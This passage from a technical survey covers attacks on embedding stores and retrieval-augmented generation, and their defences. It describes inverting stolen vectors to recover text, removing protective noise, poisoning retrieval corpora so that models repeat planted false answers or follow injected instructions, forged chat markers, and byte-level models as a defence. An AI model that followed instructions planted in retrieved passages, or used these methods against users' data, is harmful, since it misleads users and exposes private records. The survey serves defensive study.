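*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes the middle two, ALGEN and Zero2Text. In ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator on their own embedding model, then finds a single matrix that converts the stolen vectors to that model's format. Zero2Text needs no training beforehand. An ordinary language model generates candidate sentences, the attacker embeds them with the original model, and the program uses each resulting vector to improve its conversion between the two formats.

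Hiding the choice of embedding model would stop all three, but not necessarily vec2vec, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Vec2vec translates vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. Two embedding models give the same sentence quite different numbers, but they tend to place the same sentences close together. If "tea" is near "coffee" and far from "tax" in one model, it probably is in the other. Given enough vectors from each, a program can look for a translation that makes the two patterns match, even if the two sets come from different texts.

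During training, vec2vec has to satisfy three main conditions:

- A second network must not be able to tell translated vectors from real vectors of the known model.
- A vector translated there and back must end up close to where it started.
- The similarities between vectors must survive the translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the translation by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to 8,191 others. On texts like those in training, it was 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Translation was much less accurate on hospital notes. It found the right note only 1% of the time when translating from GTR-base to the E5 model, but 51% of the time from GTR-base to Granite. The 100% scores for two other models, GTE and Stella, are weaker evidence that the translation works, because their vectors for the ordinary texts already matched without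 it.

Recovering a text is harder than picking the right vector from a list of candidates, because the attacker has no such list. After translating the vectors, the attacker still needs an inversion method for the known model. Jha and colleagues used a zero-shot method, which needs no training for the particular embedding model, and describe the results as enough to classify documents and infer facts about them, such as the topic of an e-mail. The attack also needs many stolen vectors, so it threatens large databases more than a handful of leaked vectors. The main experiments used a million vectors from each model, and training was so unstable that the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

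### Gaussian noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each number in a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues drew the random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Search quality fell by only 2%, while the attack's BLEU score dropped to 13% of its original value.

Search still works because the noise shifts each vector in a random direction, nearly at right angles to any particular question. A 768-dimensional vector of length 1 moves by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, but its similarity with the question typically changes by only about 0.01. Vec2text is affected more because it uses the whole vector. If the attacker can get only noisy vectors for their own guesses too, Vec2text has to compare two noisy vectors, and the noise in the difference grows to about 0.39. Once the guess is nearly right, this noise is larger than the remaining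 error, and the corrections go wrong.

#### The attack that removes the noise

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a network to clean the vectors first. The obvious way to train it would be to show it noisy and clean versions of the same vector, but they assumed that the attacker never sees a clean one. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, gets around this. If y is a noisy vector with d numbers, σ² is the variance of the noise and h(y) is the cleaned vector, the average squared error equals the average of

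|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The first term measures how far the cleaning moves the vector. The second contains the divergence, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. This term therefore penalises a network that simply copies the noise. The formula does not include the clean vector.

Take a single number whose clean values average 1 when squared, with noise of variance 0.25. The noisy values then average 1.25 when squared. If the cleaning just multiplies each value by a, the formula becomes

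1.25(1 − a)² + 0.5a − 0.25

This is smallest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.2. Someone with the clean values would get the same answer, because the true error, (1 − a)² + 0.25a², also reaches its minimum of 0.2 at a = 0.8. The attacker only needs to know σ, which they can estimate to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

Wang and colleagues then trained the cleaning network together with vec2text. The table shows BLEU scores for two embedding models at the usual noise level of 0.01, with outputs of up to 32 tokens.

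| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vec2text, no noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary vec2text, noisy vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| A zero-shot method, noisy vectors | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Vec2text with the noise removed | 48.8 | 31.5 |

The new attack recovers between 70% and 80% of what was possible without noise. It still scored 39.7 on GTR-base when the researchers doubled the noise without retraining. A real attacker might do better, because anyone can run a public model like GTR-base on their own texts to get clean vectors and train the cleaning network on them. The earlier figures for noise therefore measure protection only against an attacker who doesn't try to remove the noise.

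#### Rounding

Seputis and colleagues tested a related defence, which rounds each number to one of about 256 values. Search scores barely changed on five collections, while the attack's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one and from 35.9 to 27.3 on another. This effect is surprisingly large, because rounding changes the numbers much less than the usual noise does. If the largest number in a vector is 0.2, each number changes by at most 0.0008. It would be unwise to rely on rounding, because the result needs confirming and, as the researchers acknowledge, an attacker could train on rounded vectors. However, rounding also saves storage, so there is little reason not to do it.

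### Concept-aware noise

Uniform noise disturbs harmless information as much as sensitive information. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that puts most of the noise in the dimensions that sensitive words affect most. The data owner lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases, and a program finds those dimensions by comparing the vectors of sentences with and without the words.

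A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise. The table shows results for FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. Leakage is the share of sensitive words that vec2text recovered.

| Budget ε | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, concept-aware | Search score, uniform noise | Search score, concept-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.4% | 77.4% | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
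| 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 8.5% | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Concept-aware noise is better in every row, but not by enough to solve the problem. At the setting that keeps search nearly intact, the attack still recovers more than half of the sensitive words. Cutting leakage to 8.5% reduces the search score by more than half.

The benefit of concept-aware noise was larger for some kinds of information. In hospital notes, with a budget of 10, uniform noise reduced the leakage of patients' sex from 88.4% to 43.4%, and concept-aware noise reduced it to 28.5%. Leakage of diseases fell from 70.4% to 23.3% with uniform noise and to 18.3% with concept-aware noise. However, the owner has to know in advance what is sensitive. When Tsai and colleagues protected the days of the week, leakage of those words fell by 76%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 12%.

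The method has a formal guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal. For any two texts, the chance of producing a given noisy vector can differ by a factor of at most e^(ε × distance), where ε is the privacy budget and distance is measured between the texts' vectors. With a budget of 10 and a distance of 1, that factor is about 22,000. The bound therefore makes texts with very close vectors hard to tell apart, but it guarantees little for texts on different subjects. Tsai and colleagues did not test an attack that tries to remove the noise.

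### Secret scaling

Another proposed defence is to multiply every stored vector and every query vector by the same secret number. Search still ranks documents in the same order, but vec2text fails because it was trained on vectors of the usual length.

An attacker can undo this scaling without knowing the secret number. Suppose the original vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the secret number is 7. The database stores (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7. Dividing the stored vector by its length (normalising it) gives (0.6, 0.8) again. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats secret scaling as equivalent to no defence.

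Applying the same secret rotation to every vector would preserve the search results, and normalisation would not undo it. But a thief with enough rotated vectors could probably still translate them using vec2vec, because it is designed for vectors from an unknown model and rotated vectors pose much the same problem.

### Decoy queries

Feng and colleagues propose leaving the document's own vector out of the database. A language model writes a set of questions and search phrases that the document would answer. The system sorts them into ten groups by meaning, picks one from each, and stores the vectors of these "shadow" queries in random order. A separate table links each vector to its document. When a user's question is close to a shadow query, the system returns the linked document.

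Feng and colleagues tested this on samples from ten collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens. The figures below are averages calculated from their results. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) compares the recovered text with the document, and the search score (NDCG) is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Word overlap after the attack | Search score |
|---|---|---|
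| None | 0.91 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.429 |
| Decoy queries | 0.27 | 0.415 |

Some losses were larger than the average. On ArguAna, where the task is to find a counter-argument to a claim, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. The database also has to store ten vectors per document instead of one.

Decoys don't stop the inversion. Before any attack, the word overlap between the decoys and their documents averages 0.28, almost the same as after the attack. This suggests that vec2text recovers the decoys nearly intact and that all the protection comes from what they leave out. That protection may be limited, because a document's ten decoys together contain about 65% of its tokens on average. An attacker who knew about the scheme and tried to piece documents together from their decoys reached an average overlap of 0.34.

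Overlap is also a poor measure of harm. A decoy written for a medical record could name the patient and the disease in one short question, and short texts are the easiest to recover. An owner could instruct the language model to leave out names, but then users could no longer search by name. Decoys seem better suited to keeping a document's exact wording confidential than to hiding its subject.

### Encryption and access control

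Disk encryption protects the vectors on stolen drives and backups without affecting search results. It does not protect them from an intruder on the running system or a dishonest employee of the host, because an ordinary database has to decrypt vectors to compare them. If the owner encrypts the vectors before uploading them, the host can't search them, because ordinary encryption doesn't preserve the distances between them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate similarities without decrypting anything, but it needs far more computing power. An owner who doesn't trust the host can also run the database on its own machines.

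Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention periods that suit their source texts. Only people who may read a patient's notes should be able to export the vectors made from them, and an organisation that deletes a note should also delete its vector, including any copies in backups. Restricting access to the embedding model is less useful, because many such models are public. Passwords and other secrets that nobody needs to search for should be removed before embedding, so that an attacker cannot recover them from the vectors.

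## Poisoned retrieval: documents written to sit close to many questions

Someone who can add documents to a database of text embeddings can influence what a language model tells other people, which a thief who only copies the database cannot do. Many of these databases contain web pages, wiki articles or files shared by colleagues, so an attacker may only need to publish or share a document to add it.

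### How one passage displaces another

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the language model the few stored passages nearest to the user's question, often five. Suppose a town's chatbot uses only the nearest two, and a user asks when the pharmacy closes on Sunday. The question's vector is (3, 4).

| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The pharmacy stays open until midnight on Sunday" (false, added by an attacker) | (8, 15) | 84/85 = 0.988 |
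| "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m. on weekdays" | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.969 |
| "Sunday hours: 10 a.m. to 4 p.m." (correct) | (7, 24) | 117/125 = 0.936 |
| "Parking is free after 6 p.m." | (24, 7) | 100/125 = 0.800 |

Before the attack, the model received the weekday hours and the correct Sunday hours. Now it receives the false passage and the weekday hours, although the attacker has not changed or deleted anything.

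Researchers call this corpus poisoning. A poisoned passage does harm only if the search retrieves it and the model then relies on its claims or follows its instructions. Only the search depends on the geometry of embeddings.

### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried to plant wrong answers to 100 questions in each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). With five added texts per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The researchers needed no access to the embedding model. The size of the collections offered little protection because an added text competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

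Simpler versions of the attack on Natural Questions show why both the search and the model matter:

| Content of the added texts | Attacker's share of the retrieved texts | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| A false answer only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The setup favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five texts and the attacker had added five. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved.

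Newer language models differ in how readily they follow a retrieved passage. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, placed harmful instructions among the retrieved documents in 15 scenarios and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained them. The attack succeeded 7 times with GPT-5.3, 9 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times with Llama 4. An automated judge rated only one of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with five of GPT-5.3's, so the count probably includes answers that mention the instructions without endorsing them. Forged chat markers in a document could make a model more likely to follow the document's instructions.

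### Newer embedding models

An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask needs documents that come up for many different questions. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested such documents on eight embedding models, adding 50 to each collection. They prepared the documents with full access to each model, then tested them on questions they had not used to prepare them. The table shows, for six of the models, how often at least one added document reached the top 20 results.

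| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Contriever, an older model that PoisonedRAG also used, does badly partly because it ranks passages by the dot product (the sum of products) without dividing by the vectors' lengths. In the pharmacy example, doubling (5, 12) to (10, 24) would double its dot product with the question from 63 to 126 but leave the cosine similarity at 0.969. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that produces a long vector.

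Documents written to target one embedding model reached the top 20 results retrieved with another for less than 1% of questions. An attacker therefore needs the embedding model that the system uses, or a good imitation of it, but many embedding models are public.

The low figures for newer models come from one method of attack, and other methods succeed more often. In *TROPT* (2026), ten added passages succeeded for 72% to 76% of the target questions on two models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which the researchers could reach only through its API. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found the weakness in tests covering 11 datasets and eight embedding models, some of them proprietary. The zero result for GTE may therefore be due as much to the limits of the attack method as to the strength of the model.

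An attacker who can guess the question doesn't need any of these methods. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added documents that repeated a search query to two collections of about 5,200 and 3,600 documents. With the embedding model BGE-small, for every query, at least one added document reached the top ten. In a system that combined keyword and vector search, knowing two random words from a long query was enough in 39.5% of cases, and knowing four was enough in 89.5%. The collections were small, so the added documents had few others to compete with, and the researchers measured only the search, not the answers.

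The effect has therefore shrunk, at least on most newer models, for documents written to match many unknown questions, but not for documents aimed at a predictable question. Better embeddings are unlikely to reduce the effect of these targeted documents, because a good embedding model should place a passage close to the question it appears to answer.

### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs arise naturally in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose that all the questions in a large set have vectors of length 1, and that any two of them have a similarity of 0.49. The average of all these vectors has a length of √0.49 = 0.7, and its dot product with each question is 0.49. Its similarity to each question is therefore

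0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7

The average of the question vectors is closer to every question than any two questions are to each other. Only a space with many dimensions can hold this many vectors that are all equally far apart.

A passage at that point would outrank passages on the wrong subject, but not a good answer with a similarity of 0.8. A hub should therefore do the most harm when the collection has no good answer to a question.

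Attackers can create hubs far stronger than natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a single altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for only 102. Creating such a hub is probably harder with text, because an attacker has to choose whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly, as they can with an image's pixels.

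*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) suggested that the shape of the embedding space may affect the risk. Li and colleagues found that models whose vectors point in similar directions were easier to poison on MS MARCO, but they compared only seven models. Training a model to spread its vectors out did not consistently make it more robust.

#### Detecting hubs

A strong hub stands out because it appears in the results for many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs thousands of varied queries and counts how often each document appears.

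The scanner compares each count with the median, because an extreme hub distorts the average. Suppose five documents appear for 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40% of queries. The average is 10% and the standard deviation about 15 points, so the hub is only two standard deviations above average. The median is 3% and the median distance from it is 1 point, so the hub is 37 times the median distance away.

The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were in the top 20. Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. When 15 harmless hubs were also present, none of the ten planted ones were on the shortlist of ten, but a scan limited to queries on the right topic found them all.

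In a test on a million web passages with no planted hubs, 99.9% of passages scored no higher than about 5, while planted hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17. A clear gap like this would save reviewers a lot of work. However, the researchers calculated the planted hubs directly as vectors. Real documents might stand out less, and the researchers did not test attackers who try to avoid detection. The scanner would probably miss a document aimed at a single question, because such a document is not a hub.

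### Combining keyword and vector search

Keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Many systems combine it with vector search, and this combination should stop a document that matches the query's vector but not its words.

Thornton tested this with attacks that each used a pair of documents. An attack could work only if the search returned both documents for the target query. A stricter measure also required each document to appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, so that it would not attract attention.

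| Attack prepared for | Search used | Documents in the collection | Both retrieved | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | Vector | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Vector search | Combined | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Combined search | Combined | 2,000 | 100% | 20% to 44% |

On either measure, the adapted attack did better against combined search than the original attack did against vector search alone. The smaller collection may explain part of this, because the added documents had fewer others to outrank. Thornton concludes that combined search makes attacks much harder even for someone who prepares for it, but this compares the range of 20% to 44% with the original 38%, and those figures use different measures.

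Sung and colleagues' results also suggest that combined search gives only narrow protection. Their copied queries still reached the top ten for 91% of queries in one collection and 100% in the other. Keyword search helps against strange text written for an embedding model, but a document that uses the question's own words ranks highly in both kinds of search.

### Reranking

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. It is slower than comparing vectors, so systems apply it only to the best matches, perhaps the top 100.

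*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG against a reranker trained only on harmless data. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined reranking with splitting documents into short passages. Splitting can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the false answer. Both teams then adapted the attack. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions.

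| Test | PoisonedRAG, vector search only | PoisonedRAG with reranking | Adapted attack with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 72.6% | 34.8% | 72.2% |
| Nie and colleagues, GPT-4o | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |

In Yang and colleagues' test, the system also added the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so passages that already contained the question lost their advantage. The adapted attack used the reranker's weights, but a version without them still succeeded 63.0% of the time. The version with the weights succeeded with a single added passage in 58.6% of cases.

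Reranking is still worthwhile because it also improves accuracy when there is no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% in the same test. More elaborate defences are much slower. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, reduced the adapted attack's success only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and raised the time for 100 questions from 3.4 minutes to 25.3. TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of passages and resolves contradictions, reduced the attack's success to 48.0% and took 16.8 minutes.

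### Filtering suspicious passages

PoisonedRAG's attack texts contain the target question word for word, which makes them unusually easy to detect. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted only the question from these texts. The search still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard, a published filter, failed to catch rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used texts that included the question, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting they recommended. High detection rates in this field therefore need checking against differently written attack texts.

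A filter can also reject documents that contain nearly all the words of a query. In Sung and colleagues' test, this removed every full copy. Search quality fell slightly in one collection (from 0.465 to 0.440, where 1 is perfect) but halved in the other (from 0.267 to 0.134). Queries in the second collection averaged about 2.5 significant words, so many relevant documents contained them all.

Searching for near-duplicates can expose an attacker who adds several versions of one text, but it can't catch a single added passage. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, such a search also wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean documents, because standard wording recurs in those too. Sung and colleagues tried reordering the results to make them more varied, but added documents still reached the top ten just as often, probably because the method they used always keeps the best match, which may be the attacker's.

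### Limiting who can add documents

These defences are all meant to detect a bad document after it has entered the collection. An organisation can also restrict who may add documents. The risk is greatest for systems that index the open web or public wikis. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Private collections are also at risk if outsiders can share files with their users. Habler and colleagues describe a demonstration by Noma Security in which one shared Google document made Google's Gemini search leak private e-mails and files. A company could index outside files separately, or leave them out of the index until an employee approves them.

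Provenance records show who supplied a document and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true. A false page from an approved contributor would therefore pass a provenance check. Kumar and Sahaym tried giving each source a trust score, but they do not treat the result as evidence that such scores detect poisoning.

A system could also use the records to limit how many of the retrieved passages come from one source, which would stop a single contributor from supplying all five. An attacker could get around this with several accounts, or with one persuasive passage. If someone discovers an attack, the organisation can use the records to find and delete everything else the same source contributed, along with the vectors.

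## Models that read bytes instead of tokens: removing the tokeniser as a defence

Glitch tokens and alternative splits exist because a tokeniser converts text into tokens before the model processes it. Some researchers propose removing the tokeniser and letting the model read bytes. Such a model has a vocabulary of 256 byte values plus a few special tokens, and it looks up one vector per byte. Byte-level BPE also starts from bytes but then joins them into tokens, a step these models skip.

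A vocabulary this small has almost no untrained entries, because nearly every byte value is common in a large collection of text. Thirteen values never occur in valid UTF-8, so valid text can't train them, but it can't select them in an attack either. Each string also has only one byte sequence. The word "lowest", which had nine tokenisations in the toy vocabulary, is always the same six bytes.

### What longer sequences cost

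The sentence "tiktoken is great!" grows from six tokens to 18 bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, give an average of 4.35 bytes per English token for the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes about 4,350 bytes. Two parts of the model's work then grow at different rates:

- The feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they do 4.35 times as much work.
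- Attention compares each position with itself and all earlier ones. That makes 500,500 comparisons for the tokens and about 9.5 million for the bytes, or 19 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B from tokens to bytes by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, leaving the other weights in place and continuing training. On the same hardware, the converted model took 6.5 times as long to read a prompt of 64K bytes and wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. The reading slowdown stayed well below 19 times because only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention. The converted model did about as well as the original on several tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but scored four to six points lower on a Chinese exam and on following instructions.

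Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained smaller models from scratch. The byte models did better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those with the same computing budget. They measured this in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte, a popular measure, is not neutral between models that read bytes and models that read tokens. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to every option needs 8 bits per byte if it reads bytes. With Qwen3.8's vocabulary, it needs 17.9 bits per token, or about 4.1 per byte, although it has learned just as little. Accuracy on tasks is therefore a safer basis for comparison.

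### Grouping bytes

ByT5, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, processed every byte separately. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByT5 tolerated noisy text better than token-based models but needed far more computation. Later designs group the bytes inside the model, so the largest part of the network runs once per group. MegaByte used groups of a fixed length, and SpaceByte started a new group after each space.

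Pagnoni and colleagues' own model, the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict:

1. A small language model reads the text and gives each possible next byte v a probability p(v).
2. The program calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which is high when many bytes are plausible.
3. If H exceeds a threshold, the next byte starts a new group.
4. A small encoder combines the bytes of each group into one vector.
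5. The large network processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into predictions of single bytes.

Suppose the text includes the question "Who composed *The Magic Flute*?" and the threshold is 1.9 bits. Before the answer, the small model assigns equal probabilities to eight possible first letters. The entropy is 3 bits, which is above the threshold, so "M" starts a group. After "M", the model assigns a probability of 90% to "o" and 10% to "a", for an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining letters are even easier to predict, so "Mozart" forms a single group. The large network runs once for the whole name instead of six times.

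In its main test, BLT used groups averaging about 4.5 bytes, close to the length of a Llama 3 token. It scored about the same as a token-based model trained with equal computation, averaging 61.1 against 60.0 over seven tests. Groups of eight bytes would nearly halve the computation needed to run the model.

H-Net needs no separate predictor. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let the model learn its own boundaries by comparing a vector q for the current byte with a vector k for the previous one:

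p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

A new group starts if p is at least 0.5. With q = (3, 4) and k = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and p is 0.02, so the group continues. With k = (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and p is 0.5, so a new group starts. H-Net can also group the groups, and its two-stage version averages about seven bytes per final group.

Training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted the token-based Olmo 3 into a model that reads bytes, for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted model, also called Bolmo, looks one byte ahead when it divides a prompt into groups, because ordinary tokenisers also use later text to decide where to cut. It came close to Olmo 3 on most kinds of task but scored 48.9 in mathematics, compared with 55.3 for Olmo 3.

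Bytes late in a group still depend on an outdated result from the large network. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) calls this problem patch lag, and its method runs the large network at extra points inside a group to reduce it.

### Accuracy on noisy text

BLT and H-Net were both tested on a noisy version of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a passage from four options. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each byte model had about the same computing budget as the token model beside it.

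| Version of the text | Llama 3 design, 8B | BLT, 8B | Token model, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| 10% of characters missing | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Some characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |

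The byte models did better in nearly every case, and H-Net's advantage was largest when the capitals were changed. A tokeniser treats "great" and "GREAT" as unrelated tokens. Missing letters hurt the byte models almost as much as the token models. Llama 3.1, which had 16 times as much training data as BLT, matched BLT's average of 64.3% on the noisy versions, so a developer can get similar robustness from more data.

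Reading bytes is also not enough by itself to make a model better at handling noisy text. In a smaller test by Hwang and colleagues, a byte model without grouping averaged 30.7% accuracy on noisy text, about the same as a token model's 30.9%. The byte model lost less accuracy to the noise, but only because it was much less accurate on clean text.

Programming tasks show the same trade-off. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a token model with 7 billion parameters solved 32.9% of the original problems and 14.9% of the altered ones, while a byte model solved 26.2% and 18.7%. A third model, which trained mostly on tokenised text but could also read bytes, solved 32.9% and 19.1%. The byte models' advantage on altered problems came mostly from those with changed spacing and indentation.

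For spelling, the usual benchmark is CUTE, which asks models to spell words or to swap, insert and delete letters. The scores depend heavily on training:

| Comparison | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design and BLT, 8B | 27.5% | 54.1% |
| Olmo 3 and Bolmo, 7B | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B before and after conversion | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' models, 1B | 76.4% | 99.6% |

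Bolmo's training included similar exercises. Earlier byte models, including BLT, scored below the token-based Olmo 3 in the same comparison. The byte model scores higher than the token model in each row, but the last row can't be compared with the first, because a token model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to spell so much better than one with 8 billion.

### Accidental noise and deliberate attacks

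Hwang and colleagues call their altered text adversarial, but the program that made the changes didn't check which ones would fool the model. An attacker can try many changes and keep one that works. If a model handles 90% of random alterations to a message correctly, an attacker who tries 20 independent ones has an 88% chance of finding a failure.

Researchers have hardly tested byte-level language models against such an attacker. The closest evidence comes from small classifiers. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a Google text encoder that works from characters and learns to give a word and its misspellings similar vectors. They report that classifiers built on it resist typos and deliberate character changes much better than those built on other encoders. Some of this resistance would probably carry over to large models, but that is a guess that still needs to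 be tested with attacks.

### Which weaknesses disappear

Glitch tokens largely disappear, with some exceptions in models that group bytes. BLT adds vectors for sequences of three to eight bytes to its byte vectors. It stores them in large tables where many sequences share a row, so a rare string might get a vector learned partly from unrelated strings. Bolmo keeps Olmo's token vectors. For each byte, it finds the longest vocabulary entry ending there and adds that entry's vector to the byte's own. If the entry never occurred in training, its vector is still untrained, although the model also receives the bytes themselves.

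Someone who can send only text cannot make a byte-level model read that text as a different split. A caller who submits the model's input numbers directly can still send invalid UTF-8, and the model can also produce it. Zhang and colleagues found that generating output one byte at a time sometimes produced broken characters. Programs that read the output therefore need a strict decoder, for the same reason as in Yergeau's example of C0 80.

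Removing the tokeniser also closes several leaks through the vocabulary. A byte model has no merge list from which an outsider could infer what the training data contained, and its token counts don't identify it, because all byte models count text the same way. The rank of a table of output scores can't exceed the number of vocabulary entries, so an outsider can't use it to measure the converted Qwen model's hidden dimension of 5,120 when the vocabulary has only 384 entries.

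### Which weaknesses remain

Invisible characters are encoded as bytes, like any other characters. A byte model receives the regular pattern of tag characters directly, so it might even decode hidden text more easily than a token-based model. A service still has to remove these characters before the input reaches the model.

Look-alike letters still have different bytes. A byte model may work out the word from its other letters, as it does with a typo, but a keyword filter still needs a table of confusable characters.

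Byte models also need special tokens, so attackers can still forge chat markers. The converted Qwen model has 35 named special tokens, including number 257, which opens a message. The defence is simpler, though, because if the server encodes outside text as plain bytes, the numbers can't exceed 255 and no text can produce a marker. A server that searches the whole prompt for marker strings loses this protection. Even without a marker, text that imitates another speaker's style can still mislead the model.

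Embedding inversion doesn't depend on tokens either. An attacker can still collect pairs of texts and vectors from a byte-level embedding model. Poisoned documents also still work, because search compares the finished vectors.

### Is the grouping step a new target?

The position of the byte groups can change a model's answers. Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* on a 1-billion-parameter BLT model, using worked solutions to school maths problems. Removing the group boundary just before the final answer cut accuracy from 97.0% to 78.3%.

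The entropy rule has a blind spot at such places. After "16 − 3 − 4 =", the small model is sure that a digit comes next, even if it has no idea which. Ten equally likely digits give an entropy of only log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With a threshold of 3.36 bits, which starts groups at about 10% of bytes, the rule usually skips the result:

| Where groups start | Share of bytes that start a group | Calculated results correct |
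|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 26% | 76.8% |
| Entropy rule, higher threshold | 11% | 19.0% |
| After every equals sign, then by entropy | 11% | 51.8% |

Small changes in wording move the boundaries between groups. At the higher threshold, replacing "=" with "is" raised the share of results that started a group from 18.9% to 65.7%. The blind spot almost disappears at the normal setting, and the experiments did not include an attacker. Still, an attacker could look for wording that keeps an important word or number in the middle of a group, where the large network has less influence on it.

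The software Vera Zúñiga used also lets the caller set the group lengths. A public service that offered this option would bring back the problem of alternative splits, since the same text could produce different answers depending on how it was grouped.

An attacker might instead try to make the model do more computation by sending text that is hard to predict. If every byte started its own group, a model that normally averages 4.5 bytes per group would run its large network 4.5 times as often. Gibberish also takes more tokens in an ordinary model, so this kind of problem isn't new, but a service should limit the number of groups as well as the number of bytes. There seems to be no published attack of either kind on the grouping step.

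### Use in late 2026

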